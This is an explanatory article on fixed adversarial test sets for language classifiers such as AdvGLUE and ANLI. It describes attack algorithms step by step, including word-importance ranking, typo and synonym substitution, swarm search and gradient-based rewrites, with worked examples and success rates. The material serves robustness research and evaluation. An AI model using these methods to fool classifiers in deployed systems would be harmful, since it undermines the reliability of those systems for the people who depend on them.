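# Static Adversarial Benchmarks for Language Understanding Models

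## What a fixed adversarial test set is

A static adversarial benchmark is a fixed collection of test sentences that researchers have altered, or written from scratch, so that language models get them wrong while people still get them right. Every model is tested on the same sentences, so their scores can be compared. Researchers in natural language processing have built these benchmarks since about 2017, mostly for tasks that involve sorting text into a few categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

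In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with 99% confidence. An attack program then replaced "perfect" with "spotless". Any English speaker would still read the phrase as positive, but the classifier labelled it negative, with 100% confidence.

Classifiers of this kind do very well on ordinary test data. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined two of them, BERT and its later relative RoBERTa, which scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard set of film-review sentences. Despite this gap of only two points, BERT got 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" wrong, while RoBERTa got 7.2% wrong. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already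 explained that a model can score well by relying on superficial cues if those cues point to the right answer in most test examples. The word "awful", for instance, usually does mark a bad review. An ordinary test set tends to share such regularities with the training data, so it does not reliably distinguish a model that depends on them from one that reads the whole sentence. Adversarial test sets are meant to make that distinction.

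### The basic terms

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has written or altered to make a model answer wrongly, although a human would still answer correctly. "Spotless performance by the actor" is an adversarial example, and the original, "Perfect performance by the actor", is its *source sentence*.

The condition about the human reader is hard to meet. It requires *label preservation*, meaning that the correct answer must stay the same after the alteration. This is easy with images, since a little noise on the pixels does not change what a picture shows. But in text, as Jia and Liang point out, changing a single word can change the meaning drastically. In examples from Ribeiro and colleagues, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a customer's tweet to an airline leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one of two duplicate questions about England's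 population means they are no longer duplicates.

Human annotators can miss examples whose labels an attack has made wrong. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, a large fixed test set that human annotators checked. One example in the paper starts from two questions with different meanings, "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" The attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The official label remained "not equivalent", and models that answered "equivalent" counted as fooled, although on a plain reading they were right.

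To build a test set by attack, researchers need a *surrogate model* to attack, which is usually not the model that people later want to test. For AdvGLUE, the surrogates were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models (several copies whose outputs are combined). The choice of surrogate affects the scores. The extreme case is *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), an earlier collection by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019). The BERT model that writers attacked in its first round scores zero on that round's test set, because the set contains only examples that model got wrong.

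An example *transfers* when it also fools a model other than the one its makers attacked. In one film-review sentence from AdvGLUE, a primitive force seems to "bubble up"; misspelling the verb as "bybble" changed the predictions of all three surrogates, the models attacked to build the benchmark, from positive to negative. AdvGLUE examples also transferred to ELECTRA, which Wang and colleagues had not attacked. It averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

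A *fixed set* is a collection of adversarial examples that is produced once and given unchanged to every model. An *adaptive attack* is a search for new adversarial examples against the model under test, including any defence it has. Jia and Liang's 2017 experiments show the difference on a small scale. They added a misleading sentence to a paragraph before asking a question about it. In one variant, they picked the sentence at random from a handful that people had approved, without running any model. In the other, they tried each approved sentence, five at most, on the system under test and kept the one that lowered its score most. One system's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell from 80.0 to 46.9 with the random sentence and to 34.2 with the selected one. Part of the extra drop comes from counting the worst of several attempts, since human readers also scored lower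 under the second procedure (79.5, compared with 89.2 under the first).

### GLUE and the five tasks in AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE takes its tasks, training data and scoring rules from GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) gathered GLUE's nine English sentence-understanding tasks from existing datasets and set up a website that scored uploaded answers and ranked systems by their average. They included tasks with little training data to favor models that carry knowledge of language from one task to another. Nie and colleagues recount that the arrival of BERT soon forced an extension, SuperGLUE.

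AdvGLUE includes five of the nine tasks. The table below shows ordinary source sentences, shortened in places, from which adversarial examples in AdvGLUE were derived.

| Task | What the model must decide | Ordinary input | Correct label | GLUE training examples | AdvGLUE test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "The primitive force of this film seems to bubble up …" | Positive | 67,349 | 1,420 |
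| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do two questions ask the same thing? | "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" / "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" | Not equivalent | 363,846 | 422 |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Does the first text entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn." / "Severn said the people were not welcome there." | Entailment | 392,702 | 1,864 |
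| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" / "… the entire population of the Dutch Republic amounted to ca." | False | 104,743 | 968 |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the first text entail the second or not? | "… antibiotics are losing their effectiveness against illness …" / "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics." | Entailment | 2,490 | 304 |

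MNLI, QNLI and RTE are inference tasks, in which the model has to judge what follows from a given text. In MNLI and RTE, the first text is the *premise* and the second is the *hypothesis*. The sentence in the QNLI example breaks off at "ca.", just before the number, so it does not contain the answer. MNLI has three possible labels and the other tasks have two, so blind guessing is right about a third of the time on MNLI and about half the time on the others.

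Wang and colleagues left out four tasks, including CoLA and WNLI. They excluded CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, because it lacked well-defined automatic attacks. An edit that garbles a sentence may change the correct answer. They excluded WNLI because it had too little data. Of the five remaining tasks, sentiment and MNLI together supply about two thirds of the final set's 4,978 test examples.

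### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

A model can take such a test in two ways. *BERT* (2018) describes the first. Developers train a general model on unlabelled text, then train all its parameters further on labelled examples of one task, so each task has its own version of the model. The architecture changes only slightly, usually by adding a small output layer for the task, according to *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025). For SST-2, that layer gives one score for "positive" and one for "negative", and the label with the higher score is the answer. The result is a *fine-tuned classifier*. It can answer only with one of its labels, and it has learned from tens of thousands of sentences of the same kind as the test sentences, including their accidental regularities.

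A *prompted model* is a general language model that receives its task in words and answers in text. For instance, it might receive a film review with a request to say whether the review is positive or negative. It doesn't need to be trained on film reviews first, but someone has to choose the wording of the request and decide how to handle an answer like "mixed". T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), resembles a prompted model because it takes in and produces text for every task, but in the AdvGLUE experiments it had been fine-tuned like the other models.

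All ten models in those experiments were fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues left large text-generating models that see only a few examples of a task for future work. Researchers have since turned mainly to such models, and they test them in the same way. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed large language models, measures robustness as the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE, on SST-2, QQP and MNLI.

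### From reading comprehension to AdvGLUE

The work leading to AdvGLUE began with Jia and Liang (2017), who applied adversarial evaluation to reading comprehension and found that the average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted their alterations by linguistic phenomenon, so that a low score could be traced to a particular weakness, such as negation or arithmetic. For ANLI, Nie and colleagues had people write new adversarial examples over three rounds, against a stronger model each time. Ribeiro and colleagues added CheckList, a general method for generating tests from templates and organising them by the ability each one measures. AdvGLUE then combined material from all four with automatic attacks, covering five tasks on a single leaderboard.

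Naik and colleagues needed to preserve each example's label, so they could not reuse the 2017 method unchanged, because adding a distracting sentence can alter the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. They instead appended a statement that is always true. If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails that hypothesis "and true is true". The addition is clumsy but does not change the logical relation, and it still lowered accuracy. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits the same group with introducing the term "stress test" to the evaluation of inference models.

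ANLI is the least clear example of a fixed set. Nie and colleagues presented their procedure as a moving target, in contrast to static benchmarks, which models soon saturate. But the target moves only while someone keeps running new rounds. The three published rounds are a fixed set, and AdvGLUE uses them as one.

AdvGLUE takes 15% of its test set from its predecessors: 303 examples from CheckList templates, 194 from the numerical stress tests, 193 from ANLI and 57 from the reading-comprehension work. It also uses some of their distracting phrases to alter GLUE sentences. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) places AdvGLUE among the first systematic evaluations of adversarial robustness. Because of the earlier work, that claim depends on the word "systematic". AdvGLUE was new in its breadth, applying 14 attack methods under one set of rules.

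### Datasets, toolkits and the common yardstick

TextAttack, the source of the "spotless" example, is instead a toolkit that generates new adversarial examples for whichever model the user connects to it. Morris and colleagues break every attack into four components. The goal function defines success, such as a changed label. The transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and the constraints rule out edits that depart too far from the original. The search method then queries the model repeatedly to find a combination of edits that achieves the goal. Their 2020 release contained 16 attacks from the literature in this form.

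Two models attacked with TextAttack are therefore tested on different sentences, each selected because that model fails on it. The result also depends heavily on the attack, so a model's accuracy under attack means little unless the reader knows which attack was used. A small sentiment classifier that the TextAttack developers trained on 3,000 SST-2 sentences had an accuracy of 77.30% without any attack, 23.46% under an attack that edits characters, and 2.23% under one that substitutes synonyms.

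Wang and colleagues also object that nobody checks the output of toolkits. They cite an earlier evaluation in which only 65.5% of one attack's sentences were valid, so more than a third had a wrong label. A model that answers such a sentence sensibly is marked wrong, which makes it look less robust than it is. With a dataset, people can check the labels once for all users, though the question about learning MMA at 24 suggests that the check is not perfect. However, the dataset's sentences exploit the weaknesses of the surrogate models, which a newly tested model may not share.

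TextAttack and AdvGLUE both try to make results from different papers comparable. Morris and colleagues found published attacks hard to compare because researchers had tried them on different data and different models. AdvGLUE describes the same problem among defences. Some papers on robust training had reported results mainly on adversarial datasets written by people and others on automatic attacks, so their numbers could not be compared. TextAttack standardises the attacks, while AdvGLUE standardises the test sentences and is meant to show which models are more robust, which attacks work on most of them, and how often the attacks also fool people.

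To protect the benchmark, the AdvGLUE team published only a small development set and kept the test set private, so developers had to submit their models for scoring. Few did, and the leaderboard on the AdvGLUE website shows twelve entries, ten of them from the team's university on a single day in August 2021 and the last from July 2022. In January 2024 the team released the test set with detailed annotations, and anyone can now run it without submitting a model.

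## How algorithms generate adversarial sentences

Ten of AdvGLUE's fourteen attack methods alter GLUE sentences automatically. Five change individual words, and the other five rewrite a whole sentence or add to it.

### The common procedure

Three of the word-level attacks, TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, follow the same steps and differ mainly in the replacements they try.

1. Take a source sentence that the surrogate classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from GLUE's development sets, using all 872 sentences for sentiment and samples of 1,000 for the larger tasks.
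2. Remove each word in turn, have the surrogate score the shortened sentence, and rank the words by how far the score for the correct label falls.
3. Starting with the top-ranked word, propose replacements.
4. Reject any replacement that breaks a constraint, for example because it is the wrong part of speech.
5. Try each remaining replacement in the sentence and record the surrogate's new score.
6. If the label has changed, stop and output the sentence. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowered the score most and move to the next word. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

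The ranking in step 2 uses a simple formula, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) give in *TextBugger*:

importance of *w* = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without *w*)

Here *X* is the sentence, *w* is one of its words, and *F* is the surrogate's score for the correct label. Suppose the surrogate gives "The film is a quiet delight" a score of 0.96 for "positive". The scores in this example are invented.

| Word removed | Score for "positive" without it | Importance |
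|---|---|---|
| The | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| quiet | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| delight | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The program starts with "delight". Suppose the candidate replacements are "pleasure", "treat", "delightful" and "ordeal". A part-of-speech check removes "delightful", and an antonym filter removes "ordeal". The score is 0.90 with "pleasure" and 0.74 with "treat", so the program keeps "treat" and moves on to "quiet". Replacing "quiet" with "silent" lowers the score to 0.58, while "muted" lowers it to 0.37. Because 0.37 is below 0.5, the label flips to negative, and the program outputs "The film is a muted treat".

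Most readers would probably still call that favourable, but it is fainter praise than the original. The procedure tends to weaken praise because it picks whichever permitted word most lowers the score for "positive", and one good way to do that is to make the sentence less positive.

The example took eleven queries to the surrogate: one for the original, six for the deletions and four for the replacements. Real attacks need more. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports an average of 166 queries against BERT for review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words.

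If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. With two labels, that rise equals the fall in the old label's score, so the importance of "delight" would double to 1.10. This doubling never changes the order, because a word whose deletion changes the label already outranks every word whose deletion doesn't. The added term can affect the order only in tasks with three or more labels, such as MNLI.

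To test how much the ranking helps, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on attacked review sentences was 68.3% with the random choice, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found a smaller effect on MNLI, where accuracy under attack was 7.9% with the ranking, 20.2% with a random order and 27.2% with the least important words first. But their attack could make up for a bad order by changing more words. It changed 8.8% of words with the ranking, 12.2% with a random order and 15.0% with the reverse order. The ranking seems to help most by reducing the number of edits.

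The formula needs numerical scores. If a model returned only the label "positive", it would be of little use for ranking words, because most single deletions leave the label unchanged. Someone who has the model's parameters can skip the deletions and instead calculate a gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each word's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. One version of TextBugger ranks words this way.

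The ten automatic methods in AdvGLUE need quite different levels of access:

| Method | What it does | What it needs from the surrogate | AdvGLUE test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Misspells words | Scores, or gradients in one version | 933 |
| TextFooler | Substitutes words with similar vectors | Scores | 431 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Substitutes words that BERT proposes | Scores | 324 |
| SememePSO | Substitutes words with matching dictionary entries | Scores | 496 |
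| CompAttack | Combines typos and substitutions | Parameters and gradients | 362 |
| SCPN | Paraphrases to a chosen syntax | Predicted label, to see if the paraphrase worked | 672 (with T3 and AdvFever) |
| T3 | Alters a vector that encodes the sentence | Parameters and gradients | Counted with SCPN |
| AdvFever | Rewrites by template | Predicted label, to see if the rewrite worked | Counted with SCPN |
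| StressTest phrases | Append tautologies | Nothing | 1,013 (with CheckList) |
| CheckList additions | Add random web addresses and user names | Nothing | Counted with StressTest |

### Misspelled words

TextBugger can edit a word in five ways: insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a character with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard, or replace the whole word with one close in meaning. For "foolish", the results include "folish", "fo0lish" and "silly". The program tries all five edits and keeps the one that most lowers the correct label's score. Wang and colleagues list only the character edits, so in AdvGLUE TextBugger appears to produce only typos.

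Li, Ji and colleagues explain why such small changes work. The classifiers they studied look words up in a fixed dictionary, which usually doesn't contain the misspelled word. The model then represents the word with a general "unknown" vector and cannot use what it had learned about "foolish". This explanation does not apply directly to BERT, which splits rare words into smaller pieces. BERT presumably receives a typo as fragments that carry little of the word's meaning.

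AdvGLUE includes a sentence about the primitive force of a film in which "bubble" has been changed to "bybble". That one letter turned the prediction negative, although the typo hardly slows a reader down and "bubble" isn't a word of praise. The change matches one of TextBugger's edits, which replaces a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard, as "y" is to "u". But TextBugger may not have made this example. The benchmark's website, *The Adversarial GLUE Benchmark*, presents it as a typo, while a glossary in the AdvGLUE paper uses it to illustrate CompAttack. Both may be right, since CompAttack can also make typos.

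Random misspellings rarely fool classifiers. Li, Ji and colleagues modified a random 10% of the words in film reviews and fooled a linear classifier and two neural networks less than 3% of the time. The gradient version of their algorithm, TextBugger, which chooses both the word and the edit, fooled them 80% to 95% of the time. One effective edit only changed "no" to "No". The researchers guess that the word vectors were trained on text that kept its capitals, so the two forms had different vectors.

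Typos rarely spoil the meaning. AdvGLUE's "hu ge influx", for example, is ugly but still clear, and human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of TextBugger's texts. The main danger is that an edit produces a different real word. TextBugger inserts spaces only into words of fewer than six letters because a longer word might split into two real ones.

### Similar words

TextFooler looks for synonyms among word vectors. Ordinary vectors can place opposites close together, because they reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Li, Ji and colleagues found "worst" and "better" close together in one such space. TextFooler therefore uses existing vectors that were adjusted for finding synonyms. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours whose similarity to the original word is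 at least 0.7. Wang and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.8 for sentiment.

TextFooler requires a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. The whole altered sentence must also be similar enough to the original, as measured by a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. If several replacements change the label, TextFooler uses the one that leaves the sentence most similar.

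In one film review, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier changed its answer. A thesaurus might list all three replacements as synonyms, but "engineered" is much less critical than "contrived". This problem constantly arises in attacks on sentiment classifiers because reviews often express opinions through the connotations of words, which a general measure of similarity can miss.

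Jin and colleagues describe three typical errors. TextFooler may pick the wrong sense of a word, as when it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". It may break the grammar, as when "is biking" became "is motorcycle". It may also make a change that keeps the correct answer the same in one task but not in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would seldom affect the sentiment of a review, but in an entailment task, a hypothesis about a girl doesn't follow from a premise that mentions only a kid.

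The sentence-level check removes some of the worst cases. In a description of animated faces, the attack replaced "very expressive" with "very diction" when the check was off and "very affective" when it was on, which is better but still poor. The check also weakens the attack. Dropping it reduced BERT's accuracy on attacked review sentences from 11.5% to 6.2%, so some of an attack's apparent strength can come from loose constraints.

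BERT-ATTACK gets its replacements from BERT, a *masked language model*, meaning one trained to fill in missing words. BERT can therefore propose words that fit a particular sentence. In the ranking step, the attack replaces each word with a blank instead of deleting it, but when it generates replacements, it leaves the original word visible. Li, Ma and colleagues give the example "I like the cat", where "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were hidden. Leaving the word visible keeps BERT's suggestions closer to it and allows one pass through the model to produce suggestions for every position. Wang and colleagues used the top 48 suggestions for each word.

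A word can fit the context but have the wrong meaning. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so BERT-ATTACK uses a dictionary to filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks. Li, Ma and colleagues admit that antonyms and unrelated words still get through. The attack also stops at the first replacement that changes the predicted label, whereas TextFooler looks for the most similar one. In one AdvGLUE example, a review calls a film "far less funny than the original". BERT-ATTACK changed "less" to "smaller", and the prediction went from negative to positive. Readers can guess what "far smaller funny" means only by correcting the phrase.

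In its own paper, BERT-ATTACK outperformed TextFooler on full-length film reviews. It needed fewer queries per review (454 against 1,134), changed a smaller share of the words (4.4% against 6.1%) and left BERT with slightly lower accuracy (11.4% against 13.6%). Human judges labelled 85% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals. On MNLI, human accuracy fell further, from 90% to 70%. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a premise and its hypothesis share many words, so replacing a shared word can hide the connection that a reader relies on.

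Typo and word-substitution attacks also differ in how many queries they need. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) tested BERT-ATTACK and a typo attack other than TextBugger on five sentiment classifiers. BERT-ATTACK changed two or three words per sentence on average, after 85 to 135 queries. The typo attack changed fewer than two words but needed 339 to 381 queries. BERT-ATTACK fooled every model at least as often as the typo attack, but it sometimes changed the meaning, turning "ample opportunity" into "ample need" and "tremendous skill" into "most skill". All the reported success rates are multiples of 10%, and the paper does not give the number of sentences attacked, so the sample may have been very small.

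### Searching for combinations

The common procedure chooses replacements one word at a time and doesn't revisit earlier choices. It can therefore miss two replacements that have little effect separately but together change the model's predicted label. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) presents SememePSO, which searches over whole sentences instead of ranking words.

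Its substitutes come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called *sememes*. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This rule allows many substitutes. For the word "pie" in one film-review sentence, the thesaurus WordNet had no synonyms, while HowNet gave more than sixty substitutes, including "cheese", "ham" and "chocolate", which are other foods rather than synonyms. Swapping one food for another will rarely change the opinion a film review expresses, but it could easily ruin an inference example about what somebody ate.

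The attack searches the combinations using *particle swarm optimisation*, a method inspired by flocking birds. In AdvGLUE, it begins with sixty copies of the source sentence, each with one randomly chosen word replaced. The surrogate scores every copy for the wrong label, and the search ends if any copy receives that label. Otherwise the program moves each copy, word by word and partly at random, towards both its own best version so far and the best version in the whole swarm. At first the copies move mostly towards their own best versions, which keeps them exploring different combinations, and later they gather around the overall best.

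After each move, a copy may also receive another random replacement, with this probability:

1 − 2 × (words changed ÷ words in the sentence)

The probability of a random change reaches zero once half of a copy's words differ from the original. In Zang and colleagues' experiments, the search ran for at most 20 rounds. With 60 copies, that allows up to roughly 1,200 queries per sentence.

Both the dictionary and the search method affect how often an attack succeeds. Zang and colleagues attacked a BERT sentiment classifier on SST-2. Using WordNet synonyms and a word-by-word search, they succeeded on 64.6% of sentences. Switching to HowNet substitutes raised this to 74.8%, and then switching to the swarm search raised it to 91.2%. The 2024 paper *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* adapts the same kind of search to words linked by chains of association,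 which it tries to keep short enough for readers to follow.

SememePSO's typical error is to substitute a word that matches the wrong sense of the original. In AdvGLUE, people who "influenced" your life become people who "infected" it, and people who "are infected with HIV" become people who "exist infected with HIV". When annotators judged a sample of the SST-2 sentences that the attack had generated against BERT, they gave 72.0% of them the original label. They also disagreed with the official label on 10% of unaltered sentences, so the attack caused only part of the disagreement. The 65.5% validity figure that Wang and colleagues cite against toolkits comes from the same experiment and measures a rival attack, so it calls for the same caution.

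CompAttack, which Wang and colleagues implemented for AdvGLUE, searches with gradients and draws on several kinds of edit at once. It shifts the vectors of the words in the sentence so as to minimise this quantity:

‖*e*‖ + *c* · *g*(*x*′)

The first term is the size of the shift *e*. The function *g* measures how far the altered sentence *x*′ is from fooling the surrogate, and the constant *c* sets the weight of *g* relative to the size of the shift. A shifted vector usually doesn't match any real word, so CompAttack keeps it close to a set of permitted replacements: typos like TextBugger's, related words from WordNet, and words that BERT treats as similar in context. CompAttack can therefore make any of the mistakes described above, though it tries to change as few words as possible.

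CompAttack had full access to the surrogates, but on SST-2 it fooled them on only 31.9% of sentences, averaged over the three models, compared with 95.4% for TextFooler, 89.1% for SememePSO, 88.1% for TextBugger and 39.8% for BERT-ATTACK. These rates were measured before the checks that removed most of the output. Wang and colleagues don't explain the differences. CompAttack's rate may be low because it favors making few changes. BERT-ATTACK's result is more surprising given the comparison in its own paper, but that comparison used much longer reviews, and the antonym filter may remove many of its best candidates in sentiment tasks. On MNLI, BERT-ATTACK did slightly better than TextFooler.

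### Rewritten sentences

SCPN, a "syntactically controlled paraphrase network", rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern. Wang and colleagues gave it the ten most frequent patterns from a large collection of paraphrases. For each pattern, one neural network generates a full syntax tree for the new sentence, and another writes a sentence with that structure. The surrogate is used only after the paraphrases are written, to find which ones it gets wrong.

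SCPN generates every word afresh, so it can lose or invent details, and a changed number is easy to overlook in a fluent sentence. In the question about learning MMA, 26 became 24. This looks like the same kind of failure, although AdvGLUE labels the example only as syntactic and does not name the program that produced it.

T3 also works on the sentence as a whole, but it needs the surrogate's gradients. It encodes the sentence's syntax tree as vectors, with the root vector representing the whole sentence. It then adjusts the root vector in up to 100 small steps and decodes the result into words. As in CompAttack, the objective balances the size of the shift against success in fooling the surrogate. A small shift in the vector does not guarantee a small change in meaning, and because the root affects the whole sentence, any part of it can change. T3 fooled the surrogates on 97.7% of SST-2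 sentences, the highest rate of any method on that dataset. In the published example, a sentence about Steve Jobs never having let an idea go seems to differ only in "had" for "has", yet the surrogates switched from "contradiction" to "entailment".

AdvFever rewrites sentences using 23 templates, without a paraphrasing network or gradients. The templates were originally for attacking fact-checking systems and are supposed to preserve a sentence's meaning. One of them apparently rewrites "X is a Y" as "There exists a Y that goes by the name of X". That might preserve the meaning of "Paris is a city", but in the AdvGLUE review sentence "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film", the template treated everything before "is" as a name. The output starts "There exists a lot more fun than the film" and ends "that goes by the name of i 'll bet the video game". The surrogate models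 classified it as positive, which is hard to call an error.

AdvFever rarely fooled the surrogate models. It succeeded on only 0.6% of SST-2 sentences, and its highest rate was 6.6%, on RTE. Perhaps few sentences fit its templates, or the models handle most of the rewrites correctly.

### Appended distractions

The last two automatic methods keep the original words and add irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues took three endings for the hypothesis in inference tasks from the StressTest work of Naik and colleagues: "and true is true", "and false is not true", and the first repeated five times. The second ending adds a negation, which a model may have learned to associate with contradiction. The third makes the hypothesis much longer. Even the first ending, added once to the statement that bacteria are winning the war against antibiotics, changed the predicted label from "entailment" to "not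 entailment".

The other method, from CheckList, inserts randomly generated web addresses and user names like those in social media posts. In one QNLI example, it adds a random address after the question about the population of the Dutch Republic, and all three surrogates then wrongly predict that the accompanying sentence contains the answer.

These additions require no access to a surrogate, since the program does not search for anything. They are also the least likely of the automatic methods to change a sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues consider them valid by definition and did not check them as they did the other automatic attacks. However, they left the additions out of QQP, because an address attached to only one of two questions could affect whether the two still mean the same thing.

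## Adversarial examples written by people or built from templates

In the other four of AdvGLUE's fourteen sources, people wrote the examples or the rules and templates that generated them. Most of these examples add misleading text to a passage, require a difficult inference, or test a single ability with many similar sentences, rather than changing a word or two in a GLUE sentence.

### AdvSQuAD: a misleading sentence in the passage

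AdvSQuAD is AdvGLUE's name for the 2017 examples by Jia and Liang. They started from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their attack adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph without changing the original text or the question. The main version, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with an example that begins with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

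1. Change what the question asks. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The program has a fixed fake answer for each of 26 types, and here it uses "Central Park".
3. Turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
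4. Ask people to repair the statement. Five crowdworkers each edit it, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then keeps the approved sentence that lowers the tested system's score the most. This more than halved the average F1 score of sixteen systems, to 36.4, and none scored above 47. A variant called AddOneSent chooses an approved sentence at random, and the average with it was 46.6. That figure is closer to what a fixed test set measures, because every system gets the same sentence.

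The content of the added sentences misled the systems, not just the extra length. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the systems had answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the system took its new answer from the added sentence. Human readers did so in only 27.3% of their failures, so most of their mistakes were probably unrelated to the attack.

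Jia and Liang call this weakness *overstability*. A system is overstable when it treats different meanings as the same, for example by accepting a statement about NBC as an answer about ABC. Oversensitivity is the opposite error, as when a sentiment classifier changes its answer because "bubble" becomes "bybble", even though the meaning is the same. Word swaps that preserve meaning cannot reveal overstability, since a model that ignores the swap gives the right answer.

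Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with sentences added by the first three steps of AddSent. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, compared with 75.1 on ordinary paragraphs. When they changed the fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained system scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained system seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A high score on examples made by a known method may therefore only show that a model has learned the patterns that method produces.

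AdvGLUE uses this material for QNLI. Wang and colleagues pair each question with the misleading sentence and label the pair "false", because the sentence does not answer the question. In one pair, the question is what day the Super Bowl was played on, and the sentence is "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th, 1991." The pairs leave out the original passage, so the model no longer has to choose between a real answer and a misleading one. Since all 57 test pairs have the same label, a model that always answered "false" would get every one right, but BERT got only six right.

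### ANLI: writers against a model

For ANLI, Nie and colleagues gave each crowdworker a premise of several sentences and a target label (entailment, contradiction or neutral). The worker had to write a hypothesis that matched the label but that the current model would misclassify. After every attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.

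When the model made a mistake, the writer explained why it might have done so, and two other people checked the label. If the two disagreed, a third person broke the tie, and pairs still in dispute were dropped. Nie and colleagues then trained a new model on the collected examples and older data, and the writers in the next round tried to fool that model. The training data includes examples that the model answered correctly, but the development and test sets contain only verified errors.

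| Round | Model the writers faced | Source of premises | Training / development / test examples | Share of examples that were verified errors | Average attempts per premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and instructions, among others | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

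The models became harder to fool. The error rate rose slightly in round 3, but that round introduced new kinds of text, and the rate on Wikipedia premises alone fell to 6.92%.

In one example from round 3, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, follows from the premise, but the model answered "neutral". An expert who examined 500 examples from each round found that more than half required outside knowledge or reasoning from additional facts, and considered only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later classified all three development sets by the kinds of inference they require, to show which kinds each model finds hardest.

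The next table gives accuracy on the three test sets in Nie and colleagues' experiments. XLNet is another language model of the period. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Two older inference datasets | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | Two older inference datasets | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | Three older datasets and ANLI | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
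| XLNet | Three older datasets and ANLI | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | Three older datasets and ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, shown only the hypothesis | Three older datasets and ANLI | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

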